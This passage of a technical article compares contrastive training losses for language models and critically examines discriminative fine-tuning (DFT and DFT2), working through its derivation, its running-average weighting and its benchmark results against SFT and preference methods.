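| Margin ranking (hinge) | $\sum_j \max(0,\; m - s_+ + s_j)$ | 1 if $s_j > s_+ - m$, otherwise 0 | A margin $m$ |
| Pairwise logistic | $\tau \sum_j \log\big(1 + e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}\big)$ | $\sigma\big((s_j - s_+)/\tau\big)$ | One negative or more |
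| Softmax over candidates | $\tau \log\big(1 + \sum_j e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}\big)$ | $e^{s_j/\tau} \big/ \big(e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}\big)$ | Several negatives, or it reduces to pairwise logistic |
| Log-sum-exp over negatives only | $\tau \log \sum_j e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}$ | $e^{s_j/\tau} \big/ \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$ | Several negatives and a limit on training |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | $-\log \sigma(d_+) - \sum_j \log \sigma(-d_j)$ | $\sigma(d_j)$ | Each answer's probability under the sampler, which enters $d$ |

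*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. Without it, when the model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The loss adds a penalty to SFT for every token that has already occurred in the text, except the correct next one. A second version lets the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in any phrase it repeats.

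In the 9.11 example, where "11" had probability 0.6, SFT pushed the logits of "9", "11" and all other tokens by +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1. If a trainer marks "11" as bad and sets $\alpha = 1$, the pushes become +1.15, −1.2 and +0.05. The push on the wrong token doubles, but the logits of unrelated tokens now rise too, which happens whenever the bad token has more than half of the probability.

Unlikelihood suits faults with a known location, such as a repeated phrase. Most tokens in a wrong solution are harmless, so penalising them all would damage good text. Applying the formula to the whole answer has almost no effect, because the gradient is then multiplied by $\pi(y \mid x)/(1-\pi(y \mid x))$, which is tiny for any long answer. Unlikelihood also doesn't compare the wrong answer with the good one. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) calls such losses, which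 treat each answer separately, "pointwise", and calls losses that depend on the gap between two scores "pairwise".

A margin ranking loss depends on the gap between the scores a model gives to different outputs. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied one to BART, a model that summarises news articles. They had BART write several summaries of each article and ranked them by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human summary. The loss is zero only if BART's score for each summary exceeds its score for every lower-ranked one by a margin, which grows with the distance between their ranks. Before this training, BART gave the best candidate a higher probability than the worst in 54.8% of cases, barely better than chance. Training on this loss together with the SFT loss raised the figure to 79.6%, and raised ROUGE-1 on the CNN/DailyMail dataset from 44.29 to 47.78. *BRIDO* (2025) uses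 the same loss to reduce hallucination, but ranks the candidates by their similarity to one another.

In BRIO's comparisons, both summaries come from a model, so the model cannot reduce the loss merely by distinguishing human style from its own. Edunov and colleagues likewise left the human translation out of their candidate sets. They found that including it could destabilise training, because the model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the human translation slightly more probable than the other candidates.

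*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) compared four losses on a fine-tuned summariser with 500 million parameters. Its method, SLiC, ranks the model's own summaries by how closely their internal representations match those of the human summary. A hinge loss on random pairs raised average ROUGE on four datasets by 4.27% relative to the fine-tuned model. A hinge loss whose margin varied with the difference in quality raised it by 3.63%, BRIO's loss by 3.49%, and a loss that maximises expected similarity to the human summary by 3.47%. The simplest loss did best, but the other three scored too close together to rank reliably without repeated runs.

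The pairwise logistic loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss. DPO uses it with a response's score defined as the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model. DPO's $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\tau$.

The softmax loss, which researchers who train image models call InfoNCE, extends the logistic loss to several negatives. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, show that DPO is its two-candidate case. They trained a Mistral-7B model on prompts with four rated answers each, using a version of the softmax loss whose targets reflect all four ratings. The model scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the answers, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO on all six pairs. However, it won 56.9% of direct comparisons with one-pair DPO, while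 DPO on three pairs per prompt won 58.1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using more of the answers, regardless of the loss.

### The same scores under four losses

Suppose the good answer scores −1.0 per token and three negatives score −0.8, −1.5 and −3.0. The temperature is 0.3 and the hinge has a margin of 1. The model scores the first negative above the good answer and the third far below it. For the softmax loss, the three exponentials $e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau}$ are 1.948, 0.189 and 0.0013, and dividing each by one plus their sum gives the weights.

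| Loss | Weight at −0.8 | Weight at −1.5 | Weight at −3.0 | Sum | Sum once the good answer scores −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Softmax, good answer in the denominator | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Log-sum-exp over negatives only | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 1 | 1 |

All four losses depend only on differences between scores, so the sum of the weights also equals the size of the upward push on the good answer.

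DFT2, the less computationally demanding of two versions of discriminative fine-tuning, uses the log-sum-exp over negatives only. Guo and colleagues argue for this loss on the grounds that it gives more weight to negatives with higher scores, while averaged pairwise losses do not. But the pairwise logistic loss does too. In the table, it gives the hardest negative four times the weight of the next, and averaging over the three negatives would not change that ratio. The preference is weaker than under the other two smooth losses, where the ratio is $e^{0.7/0.3}$, or about ten, because no logistic weight can exceed one. When all the negatives score far below the good answer, the three smooth losses give nearly the same ratio. Only the hinge loss gives equal weight to all the negatives inside its margin.

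The weights in the log-sum-exp over negatives always sum to one and do not depend on the good answer's score. If that score rises to −0.2, the logistic and softmax losses almost stop pushing, while the log-sum-exp pushes as hard as before and divides its push among the negatives in the same proportions.

The idea of leaving the good answer out of the denominator comes from image recognition. In *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021) noticed that the InfoNCE gradient contains a common factor, one minus the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct match. That factor is 0.68 in the first state of the example and 0.13 in the second. When the task is easy, as it usually is with few negatives, the factor shrinks the whole gradient, including the useful parts. Removing it by leaving the correct match out of the denominator raised ImageNet accuracy from 56.8%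 to 61.5% with batches of 32 images, but only from 65.1% to 66.1% with batches of 1,024.

Language models usually train against a few negatives per prompt, so the argument seems to apply even more strongly to them. However, Yeh and colleagues score images by cosine similarity, which cannot fall below −1, whereas a log-probability has no lower limit. A language model can therefore keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making its negatives less probable, even when the positive already scores far above them.

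*Σ-LeWM* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the exact relation between the two losses. With the scaling factor $\tau$ left out,

$$\ell_{\text{softmax}} = \log\big(1 + \exp(\ell_{\text{negatives only}})\big).$$

The right-hand side always increases with the negatives-only loss, so for a single prompt the two losses rank any two models the same way. Across a dataset the rankings can differ, because further progress on a prompt that the model already gets right by a wide margin barely lowers the softmax loss but lowers the negatives-only loss as much as the same progress on a prompt that the model still gets wrong.

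Using a margin is a milder remedy for fading gradients. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) keeps the good answer in the denominator but subtracts a margin from its score. The margin starts at zero and increases during training. In the example, with the good answer at −0.2, a margin of 0.5 would raise the softmax loss's total push from 0.13 to 0.44. The push still fades once the good answer is well beyond the margin.

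The temperature controls how much of the push falls on the highest-scoring negative. At $\tau = 1$, the log-sum-exp weights would be 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. A low temperature is risky if some of the negatives are correct answers, because a correct answer often scores high and then receives most of the push. With the log-sum-exp over negatives, that push continues throughout training.

With a single negative, the log-sum-exp reduces to the difference $s_j - s_+$. The negative's weight is then one whatever the scores are, so the loss no longer gives hard negatives more weight.

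### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation in 2010 for models whose probabilities are too expensive to normalise. Morris (2022), in *Demystifying Noise Contrastive Estimation*, explains the idea as replacing a hard estimation problem with an easy classification problem. For each real answer, draw $K$ answers from a known noise distribution $q$, then train a classifier to tell which are real. If the model's distribution $\pi$ were the true source of the real answers, the probability that an answer is real would be

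$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x) + K q(y \mid x)} = \sigma\big(d(y)\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x) - \log K.$$

Using this formula as the classifier trains the language model itself. Training pushes the good answer up with strength $1 - \sigma(d_+)$ and each negative down with strength $\sigma(d_j)$.

Noise answers need not be wrong. If the demonstrators and the noise distribution produce an answer equally often, it appears both as a real answer and as noise, in known proportions. With the correction $\log q$, the updates that raise the answer's probability balance those that lower it once the model gives it the right probability.

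*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses this binary version and a ranking version, which is the softmax loss with $\log q(y)$ subtracted from each score. It proves that the ranking version recovers the true distribution for any number of negatives, given enough data and a model able to represent that distribution. The binary version also requires the model's scores to be normalised in the same way for every input. Ordinary language models meet this condition because their probabilities sum to one.

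Leaving out the correction changes what the softmax loss teaches. The best scores then satisfy

$$\exp\big(s(y,x)/\tau\big) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution. Suppose the demonstrators give answers A and B 20% of the time each, while the sampler gives A 20% of the time and B 2%. With total log-probability as the score and $\tau = 1$, the uncorrected loss trains the model to make B ten times as probable as A. It penalises A only because the model already knew it.

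If the negatives come from the reference model, $q$ is the reference distribution, so the log-ratio to the reference already includes the correction for $q$. With $\tau = 1$, the score $\log \pi - \log q$ again gives $\pi = p$. This is a statistical reason to subtract the reference's log-probability, in addition to the reward-maximisation argument behind DPO. The statistical reason holds only if the negatives are unfiltered samples from the reference.

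When the negatives are unchecked, this theory gives no reason to expect contrastive training to beat SFT, other than limited data or limited model capacity. Ma and Collins show that both versions become as precise as maximum likelihood only as the number of negatives grows without limit. A language model normalises its probabilities one token at a time, so it does not need the computational saving that Gutmann and Hyvärinen designed the method to provide.

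Chen, He and colleagues use the binary version in a method called NCA. Its practical advantage is that it handles each answer separately, so a fall in the good answer's probability raises the loss even if the negatives' probabilities fall further. In their pairwise experiments, NCA kept the preferred answer's probability from declining, while DPO let it decline. They report clear gains over DPO in mathematics and coding. On general chat, NCA and their softmax loss scored similarly on MT-Bench, at 7.52 and 7.63. SPACE, a method for self-play fine-tuning, also builds on noise-contrastive estimation.

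### Total, average or ratio

The simplest score is total log-probability. It measures the model's chance of writing an answer, but it falls with every token, so length can determine which pairs the model learns from. A good answer of 100 tokens at −1.0 per token scores −100, while a wrong answer of 60 tokens at −1.2 per token scores −72. The wrong answer is 28 ahead although its tokens are less probable on average. Any of the smooth losses will give this pair nearly full weight until the gap closes. If the good answer had been the short one, the pair would have had almost no effect.

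Dividing by the number of tokens removes the handicap. The two answers now score −1.0 and −1.2, so the better one ranks first. But the division also shrinks each token's share of the push as answers get longer, so a fault in a 1,000-token negative receives a tenth of the push it would receive in a 100-token negative with the same weight. It also lets predictable filler raise an answer's score. Adding 100 tokens of boilerplate at −0.1 each would lift the good answer from −1.0 to −0.55 without improving it.

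BRIO uses a compromise,

$$s(y,x) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|^{a}},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. An exponent $a$ of zero gives the total and an exponent of one gives the average, so the penalty on long answers becomes adjustable.

Zhao and colleagues trained their summarisers with SLiC, using total log-probability as the score. Before this training, the summarisers worked better with length normalisation when choosing among candidate outputs, and removing it lowered ROUGE by 5.15%. Normalisation also raised the share of Reddit post summaries with a repeated phrase from 0.26% to 0.90%. After SLiC, normalisation hardly mattered. ROUGE was 3.31% above the fine-tuned baseline without it and 3.42% above with it. Training on total log-probability can therefore correct the bias against long outputs, at least if the candidates differ only moderately in length, as summaries of the same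 text do.

The log-ratio to a reference model starts at zero for every answer, so long answers don't start at a disadvantage, but changes still add up over tokens. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer and 10 to that of a 1,000-token answer. If the good answers in a dataset tend to be long, small changes in favour of long-winded text can widen the gap between the scores of good and bad answers.

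A higher log-ratio for the good answer also does not guarantee that the model ranks it as more probable. Take the two answers with total log-probabilities of −100 and −72, and suppose that training moves them to −95 and −80. The good answer's log-ratio is now 13 higher than the bad one's (+5 against −8), yet the model is still $e^{15}$ times as likely to write the bad answer. This helps explain why preference-tuned models often rank pairs incorrectly by probability. It is also why the checker-based method with the growing margin uses the average log-probability instead of a log-ratio. According to its paper, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averages clipped ratios to an earlier copy of the model, so the gap can grow without making right answers more probable than wrong ones.

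| Score | Long answers before training | Long answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Far behind short ones | Each token receives the full push |
| Log-probability per token | Roughly level with short ones | Each token's push shrinks with length |
| Log-ratio to a reference | Exactly level | Small changes per token add up to large gaps |

The score alone does not determine how long the trained model's answers will be. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2, answers averaged 1,868 in length for the preference method SimPO, 1,477 for DPO and 1,359 for discriminative fine-tuning. SimPO's answers were the longest even though it uses log-probability per token and a fixed margin, which might be expected to curb length better than DPO. The score equalises how training treats answers of different lengths, but the model also learns from the data how much to write.

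When demonstrations are contrasted with model-generated negatives, log-probability per token is a sensible default score because it needs no second model and keeps length from dominating the comparison. The log-ratio to the reference model is better when the negatives are plain samples from that model, because it then corrects for the noise distribution.

### The SFT anchor

Because the hinge, logistic and softmax losses depend only on gaps, nothing in them keeps the good answer probable in absolute terms or protects the model's general fluency. An SFT anchor adds the missing pressure:

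$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The anchor's push on the good answer's log-probability stays constant as the contrastive push fades. Unlike a margin, it doesn't also push the negatives further down. It acts on every token of the demonstration, which helps because a model writes one token at a time, and scoring whole answers in the right order doesn't guarantee sensible next tokens.

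Liu and colleagues show that contrastive training needs the SFT term as an anchor, but that too strong an anchor hurts performance. They kept the SFT term fixed and varied the weight on the contrastive term. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 with no contrast to 46.01 at a weight of 1 and 47.78 at a weight of 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000. With the contrastive loss alone, the model could no longer write summaries, though it could still choose well among summaries written by BART, with a ROUGE-1 of 47.28. The best weight of 100 does not transfer to other methods, because it depends on the units of the scores and the size of the margins.

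Adding an anchor helped less in other experiments. In translation, Edunov and colleagues obtained 32.45 BLEU with a sequence-level loss alone and 32.85 when a token-level anchor made up 30% of the total loss. Zhao and colleagues kept about 85% of SLiC's gain without an anchor. They also found that penalising changes from the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on the human summary worked as well as an SFT term.

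Those two experiments began with models that had already learned their task. Guo and colleagues instead started from the pretrained Mistral-7B and used the model's own samples as negatives. SimPO averaged 51.40 over seven benchmarks, and 60.13 with an SFT term added. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the SFT term raised accuracy from 2.58% to 42.53%. The SFT term seems to matter more when the model has not had a separate SFT stage. Plain SFT averaged 61.79, so adding the term closed most of the gap between SimPO and SFT, but the combination still scored lower than SFT alone.

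The log-sum-exp over negatives has a partial anchor built in. Expanding it gives

$$\tau \log \sum_j e^{(s_j - s_+)/\tau} = -s_+ + \tau \log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

If the score is total log-probability, the term $-s_+$ is the SFT loss for the good answer, at full weight throughout training. If the score is log-probability per token, the term is that loss divided by the answer's length. But the other term pushes the negatives down just as hard, and because the good answer usually shares many words and phrases with them, its probability can still fall. The good answer's log-probability is therefore worth logging separately from the gap.

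## Discriminative fine-tuning from demonstrations alone

Discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) replaces SFT with a single contrastive stage. It needs only demonstrations, because the model writes its own negatives before training starts. Guo and colleagues report that it beats SFT by about one point on average over seven benchmarks. Their derivation is harder to accept than their scores. At the temperature they chose for DFT, the objective they derive is the SFT objective, so any difference between the two methods must come from the way DFT approximates it. (Dynamic fine-tuning, which has the same initials, is a different method that reweights the demonstration's tokens and uses no negatives.)

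### Estimating a sum over all texts

DFT maximises $P_d(y \mid x)$, the good answer's share of a softmax over every possible text. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by the temperature $\tau$ gives the loss for one demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L}(y,x) = -s(y,x) + \tau \log g(x), \qquad g(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\big(s(y',x)/\tau\big)$$

The first term raises the good answer's score, and the second lowers the scores of all texts. Computing the second term directly is infeasible because it includes a sum over every possible string of tokens.

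DFT estimates the sum by importance sampling. It draws a few texts from a distribution $q$ and divides each text's entry by the probability of drawing it:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}\big[w(y')\big], \qquad w(y') = \frac{\exp\big(s(y',x)/\tau\big)}{q(y' \mid x)}$$

If $q$ produces one text twice as often as another, each appearance of the first counts half as much. The average is therefore correct for any $q$ that can produce every text. Guo and colleagues want a $q$ that takes little compute to sample from, has computable probabilities and mostly yields bad answers. They use the pretrained model, frozen before fine-tuning. In their chat experiment, they also give it the system message "You are an unhelpful assistant."

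Training needs the gradient of $\tau \log g$, which is $\tau \nabla g / g$. Averaging over samples estimates both $g$ and $\nabla g$ without bias, but dividing by a noisy estimate of $g$ introduces one. If the estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, it correctly averages 1, while its reciprocal averages 1.33. DFT therefore keeps a running estimate $u$ for each prompt and updates it whenever the prompt comes up:

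$$u \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,\bar w$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight of the $B$ negatives in the current step, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count relative to the past. Training then descends the gradient

$$-\nabla s(y,x) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{w_j}{u}\,\nabla s(y_j,x),$$

in which $w_j/u$, divided by $B$, is the strength of the push against negative $j$. A full run goes as follows.

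1. Sample $B$ answers per prompt for every planned pass over the data. The chat experiment makes two passes with $B = 2$, so each prompt has four negatives. The mathematics experiment makes three passes with $B = 4$, so each prompt has twelve.

2. Set $u$ to 1 for every prompt.

3. For each demonstration in a batch of 128, take $B$ negatives that training has not yet used. Compute their log-probabilities under the current model and under the frozen one, and from these the weights.

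4. Update $u$ for each prompt in the batch, then update the model with the gradient above.

The sampling temperature is 0.7, each token is drawn from the 50 most likely, and answers are at most 320 tokens long. The code tracks $\log u$ instead of $u$ to avoid numbers too small to store. For example, a 320-token answer with a log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about $10^{-139}$.

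Guo and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of algorithm converges, but it offers little assurance about a chat run that updates each prompt's $u$ only twice. In *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the broader family of losses that take the logarithm of an average of exponentials. They write that existing algorithms for these losses suffer from non-convergence and numerical instability. Tianbao Yang, the senior researcher behind DFT, co-wrote the paper.

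### DFT2 and the cost of training

DFT divides each negative's weight by $q$, the negative's probability under the frozen model, so it must compute $q$ for every negative. DFT2 drops this division and changes the score $s$ from total log-probability to log-probability per token, which makes a negative's weight $\exp(s/\tau)$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Guo and colleagues justify this shortcut in two ways, neither of which is convincing. They argue that samples from the pretrained model score so much higher than random text that a sum over a few samples approximates the sum over all texts. Their measurements do show a large difference in scores, but there are so many random texts that they dominate the sum anyway. Suppose that random text scores −12 per token. At $\tau = 0.3$, each such text adds about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ to the sum, while no answer can add more than 1. With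 a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{450}$ texts of 100 tokens, so random text of that length would contribute about $10^{433}$, and with no limit on length the sum is infinite.

They also argue that the division by $q$ is unimportant because a language model's samples all have roughly the same score per token. But samples with the same score per token can have very different probabilities if their lengths differ. At −0.5 per token, a 200-token sample is $e^{50}$ times less probable than a 100-token one, so the exact weights would put almost all of the push on the longer sample. Dropping the division spreads the push more evenly, which is probably an improvement, but it makes DFT2 a different objective rather than an approximation of DFT.

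DFT2 is better understood as a contrast between the good answer and a small pool of negatives. Its loss takes the log-sum-exp over the negatives only, and because this leaves out the good answer, the loss has no lower bound. DFT's sampled estimate has the same weakness, since it includes the good answer only if the pretrained model generates it word for word.

Both versions are slower than SFT because each demonstration brings $B$ more answers to process. On four A100 graphics processors, the chat runs took 9.21 hours with DFT and 7.27 hours with DFT2, compared with 7.34 hours for SFT followed by DPO. These times exclude the 1.33 hours spent generating the negatives. DFT2 also saves memory because it doesn't need the frozen model during training. But the frozen model's probabilities never change, so DFT can compute them once and store them. The released code has an option for this, described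 on the *MetaMath-Mistral-7B-DFT2* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models.

### At temperature 1, the exact objective is SFT

DFT scores an output by its total log-probability. Guo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and chose 1.0 in both experiments. With this score and temperature, $P_d$ equals the model's own $\pi$, so $g(x) = 1$ and the exact loss is the SFT loss. Guo and colleagues describe the second term of their objective as a penalty on possibly bad outputs, but at a temperature of 1.0 that term is zero whatever the model's parameters.

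With a temperature $\tau$ below 1, the exact objective would spread probability more widely than SFT does, although the word "discriminative" suggests the opposite. The loss is smallest when $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)^{\tau}$, where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution. At $\tau = 0.8$, if the demonstrators give one answer ten times as often as another, the model that minimizes the loss gives it only 6.3 times as often.

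The gradient leads to the same conclusion. If $u$ stays fixed at its correct value of 1, the factor $\pi/q$ weights each negative as if the current model had generated it. The gradient terms that lower the probability of a model's own unfiltered samples average to zero. In theory, DFT therefore gets closer to SFT as $B$ increases, and with unlimited negatives at each step it would train the same model.

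In practice the pushes do not cancel, partly because of how the negatives are sampled. The formula divides by each text's ordinary probability under the pretrained model, but sampling with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 50 tokens produces the most probable texts more often than that probability indicates. The correction is then too weak for those texts, which leaves a net push against them.

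The small number of samples also matters. Suppose one negative in a hundred has a weight of 100 and the others have weights near zero. The average is 1, as it should be, but a chat run draws only four negatives per prompt and will usually miss the one with the large weight. When a large weight turns up, it also increases $u$, the number it is divided by. With $u = 1$ beforehand, $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.85$, the weight of 100 gives a push of $100/(0.15 + 85) = 1.17$. A large weight means the current model favours a text much more than the sampler does. Capping the push on such texts leaves the other pushes unbalanced, so on average training moves the model away from what the sampler tends to write.

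DFT can teach a model something that SFT does not, but the difference comes from the sampling and the running average. If the samples are worse than the demonstrations, moving the model away from the samples may well help.

### How the running average limits the push

Guo and colleagues present $u$ as a way to estimate the gradient more accurately. In the algorithm as printed, it also weakens the push on the negatives. The total push in DFT2 is $\bar w/u$, because the negatives' weights average $\bar w$. With the chat settings $\tau = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a single negative that scores −0.9 per token has a weight of $e^{-3} = 0.0498$. The first update gives $u = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.0498 = 0.1448$, so the push is $0.0498/0.1448 = 0.34$. With $\gamma = 1$, $u$ would equal the weight and the push would be 1.

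The next table repeats the calculation for other scores, assuming that the negatives drawn on the second visit to the prompt score the same as those drawn on the first.

| Negative's score per token | Push on first visit | Push on second visit | Push if $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1 |
| −3.0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1 |

The brake almost eliminates the push on a negative once it has become improbable, whereas without it training pushes improbable negatives as hard as probable ones. The mathematics runs used $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, which make the brake much stronger at first. A negative at −0.9 would receive a push of 0.0025 on the first pass through the data, 0.05 on the second and 0.50 on the third.

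DFT reduces the push against a negative according to the probability of the whole answer, so the reduction takes effect sooner. A 320-token negative that is equally probable under the current model and the sampler has a weight of 1, meaning it gets the full push. If each token then becomes 1.4% less probable under the current model, the whole answer becomes about 90 times less probable, and its weight falls to 0.07 with $u = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.85$. DFT's training should therefore resemble SFT once the model has moved even slightly away from the sampler.

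The recorded log-likelihoods are consistent with this. The log-likelihood of the good answers changed in nearly the same way under DFT as under SFT, but it fell under SimPO, which was trained on the same negatives. DFT lowered the log-likelihood of the generated negatives, so the push against them has some effect before it fades.

The brake also supplies the lower bound that DFT2's objective lacks. Each update follows the gradient of

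$$-s(y,x) + \frac{\tau}{\gamma}\log\big((1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,\bar w\big),$$

where $u$ is the value before the update. Differentiating this expression reproduces the printed update exactly. As the negatives become less probable, $\bar w$ approaches zero, but the term $(1-\gamma)\,u$ remains and stops the logarithm from falling further. It acts like a fixed rival in the softmax, taking the place of the missing good answer. For DFT2's first visit to a prompt, the second term cannot go below −0.77. With $\gamma = 1$, the fixed term disappears and the loss again has no lower bound.

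All this depends on the starting value of $u$. For DFT at temperature 1, a starting value of 1 is exactly right, since $g(x) = 1$. For DFT2 it is too high, about twenty times the weight in the example above, which weakens the push. If $u$ started at zero instead, the first push would be $1/\gamma$, slightly stronger than with no running average. The name of the released chat run on Hugging Face's *Mistral-7B-DFT* page contains "u_init0". Because the method stores $\log u$, the zero most likely means $\log u = 0$, so $u$ starts at 1, as in the printed algorithm.

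### Results against SFT and other contrastive methods

In the mathematics experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the pretrained Mistral-7B on MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 worked solutions to mathematics questions. They tested the trained model on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Training on MetaMathQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.7 | 28.2 |
| DFT | 79.15 | 28.34 |
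| DFT2 | 78.77 | 28.62 |

The gains are small. DFT answers about 19 more of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly than SFT, and its 0.14-point advantage on MATH amounts to seven of 5,000 problems. Chance alone would often produce a difference close to the one on GSM8K between two equally good models. The comparison is also uneven, because the SFT figures come from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which other researchers released. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and temperature for DFT but describe no matching search for SFT in this experiment.

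The chat experiment is better controlled. It uses 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with the preferred answers as demonstrations and the rejected answers discarded. Guo and colleagues started each method from the pretrained Mistral-7B, trained on the same preferred answers, and gave the contrastive methods the same generated negatives. They searched over learning rates for both SFT and DFT.

Most of the other methods are preference methods, used here with generated answers in place of rejected ones. SPIN uses the DPO loss, DPO-p modifies DPO to keep the preferred answer probable, and KTO treats each answer as good or bad on its own. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks and the average of all seven. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The benchmarks not shown are MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun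 refers to.

| Training on UltraFeedback | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 48.22 | 51.20 | 52.23 | 62.84 |
| DFT2 | 45.49 | 51.20 | 54.14 | 62.56 |
| ORPO | 45.41 | 53.41 | 48.26 | 61.97 |
| SFT | 45.26 | 49.72 | 50.04 | 61.79 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | 42.53 | 43.62 | 49.59 | 60.13 |
| KTO | 43.97 | 38.08 | 49.32 | 59.53 |
| SPIN | 46.02 | 23.11 | 49.91 | 57.80 |
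| DPO-p | 40.48 | 25.32 | 48.66 | 57.33 |
| DFT with $\gamma = 1$ | 22.14 | 19.96 | 45.38 | 52.45 |
| SimPO | 2.58 | 18.85 | 52.08 | 51.40 |

DFT beats SFT by 1.05 points, and DFT2 beats it by 0.77. Guo and colleagues conclude that the other methods cannot improve on SFT with these negatives, although ORPO beats it by 0.18 points and has the best IFEval score in the table. DFT and DFT2 also have higher win rates than SFT on AlpacaEval 2. With real preference labels, SFT→PO scores about the same as DFT on the seven benchmarks.

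GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for about 70% of DFT's gain over SFT. TruthfulQA alone accounts for three quarters of DFT2's gain, and on the other six benchmarks DFT2 leads SFT by only 0.2 points on average. A higher TruthfulQA score does not always mean a better model. When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SFT and then applied SimPO with the generated negatives, its TruthfulQA score rose to 66.47, but its GSM8K score fell to 2.43.

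The low averages come mostly from IFEval, where SPIN, DPO-p and SimPO score 18 to 25. A pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format, and a loss on the gap between two answers does little to teach it. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work found gains from such methods when training started from an SFT model. The table therefore shows that these methods, which were not designed to replace SFT, are poor substitutes for it.

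However, DPO and SimPO did not work here even when they started from an SFT model. With the generated negatives, SFT followed by DPO averaged 58.57 and SFT followed by SimPO averaged 56.98, both below SFT alone. GSM8K accuracy after the DPO stage was only 30.71. Repeatedly lowering the probability of the model's own samples can evidently damage skills it learned during SFT.

### Which parts of the method matter

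The most informative test varies $\gamma$ in DFT while keeping everything else the same.

| $\gamma$ | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 48.22 | 52.50 | 62.82 |
| 0.85 | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |
| 0.90 | 47.84 | 50.46 | 62.69 |
| 0.95 | 46.47 | 51.94 | 62.52 |
| 1.00 | 22.14 | 19.96 | 52.45 |

Guo and colleagues take the collapse at $\gamma = 1$ as evidence that the running average improves the gradient estimate, but the brake explains the sudden drop better. The lower bound on the loss exists for every $\gamma$ below 1 and disappears at 1, whereas a loss of accuracy should lower performance gradually. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest negatives already make up 95% of the update to $u$, so averaging removes very little noise, yet the score is 10 points higher than at $\gamma = 1$. Starting $u$ from the first batch's own weights instead of 1 would help to separate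 the two explanations.

The results also suggest that limiting the push against the negatives matters more to DFT than making it strong. When that push is at full strength and never fades, DFT scores 9 points below SFT, even though the good answer still receives the full SFT push. All the settings that beat SFT let the push against the negatives fade.

Changing the number of negatives has much less effect.

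| Negatives per step | DFT | DFT2 | SimPO with an SFT term | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.33 | 62.43 | 60.07 | 57.41 |
| 2 | 62.84 | 62.56 | 60.13 | 57.80 |
| 4 | 62.47 | 62.31 | 59.60 | 57.42 |

Guo and colleagues suspect that four negatives led to overfitting, and report that four worked better than two on the larger mathematics dataset. They also found that adding a second negative improved AlpacaEval 2 results much more than it improved the benchmark average. With one negative per step, the log-sum-exp cannot give harder negatives more weight, yet DFT already achieves half of its gain over SFT and DFT2 achieves most of its gain. This weighting can therefore explain only part of the improvement.

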